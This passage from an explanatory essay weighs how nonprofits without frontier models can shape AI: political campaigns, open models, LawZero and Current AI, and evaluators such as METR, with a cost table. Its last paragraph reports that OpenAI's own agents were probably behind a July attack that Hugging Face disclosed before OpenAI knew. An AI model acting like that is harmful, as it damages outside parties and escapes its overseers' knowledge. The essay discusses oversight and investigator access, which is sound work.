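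Hashim thinks Leading the Future failed mainly because voters wanted regulation. If he is right, the safety groups can't take much credit for the change in mood, although they gave politicians some protection against attacks. The clearest decision that anyone changed was Brockman's. He withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected, and Transformer's reporting had apparently helped to provoke them. (Hashim edits Transformer, so he has a reason to mention it.)

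An American charity can't legally support or oppose a candidate, so a donor who wants to do so has to give through a different kind of organisation. A nonprofit AI laboratory that became associated with one party could also lose credibility with the other.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Cost | Permission from the leaders | Risk of adding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open copies | Under $3 million a year for EleutherAI; about $3 million for Olmo 3's final runs, plus data, development and staff | Not needed, though companies often supply chips or money | Small while stronger open-weight models exist, but companies can hire the team |
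| A different kind of AI | Up to C$300 million for LawZero; over $400 million committed to Current AI | Needed for LawZero's guard to protect the leaders' models, but not for a separate public product | Small so far, larger if the research also makes models more capable |
| Influence without models | $17 million for METR in one grant; a few million dollars for a political campaign | Essential for investigations inside a company, but not for forecasts, letters or elections | Very small, apart from forecasts that encourage a race |

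The amounts in the table add up to less than the middle budget of $1 billion, which would leave a nonprofit about 1.6 years behind the frontier after one year's spending. The comparison is inexact, since some amounts cover several years and Current AI's money is mostly unspent. The results aren't comparable either, because a project that overtook the leaders could decide how the first advanced AI behaves, and none of these organisations could.

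### What outsiders can see

Organisations without frontier models see only what companies show them. The outside researchers at OpenAI in August relied on the company for their records. The evaluators who now have longer access work on the companies' terms.

Companies may keep quiet about the things that matter most. Hashim and Irwin mention a friend of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel who works at Anthropic and expects AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The friend claimed to have inside information. Patel thought that if Anthropic's employees really believed this, they should publish the evidence. We can't conclude from one anonymous remark that such evidence exists, but outsiders can't check.

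Building its own model would have limited value for a nonprofit. It would learn everything about a model a year or two behind the leaders', but nothing about what they were running in private. A law that forced companies to admit investigators would help more, and a nonprofit can argue for such a law without having a model.

Outsiders sometimes learn what an AI system has done before the company running it does, because the system's actions can affect people outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible.
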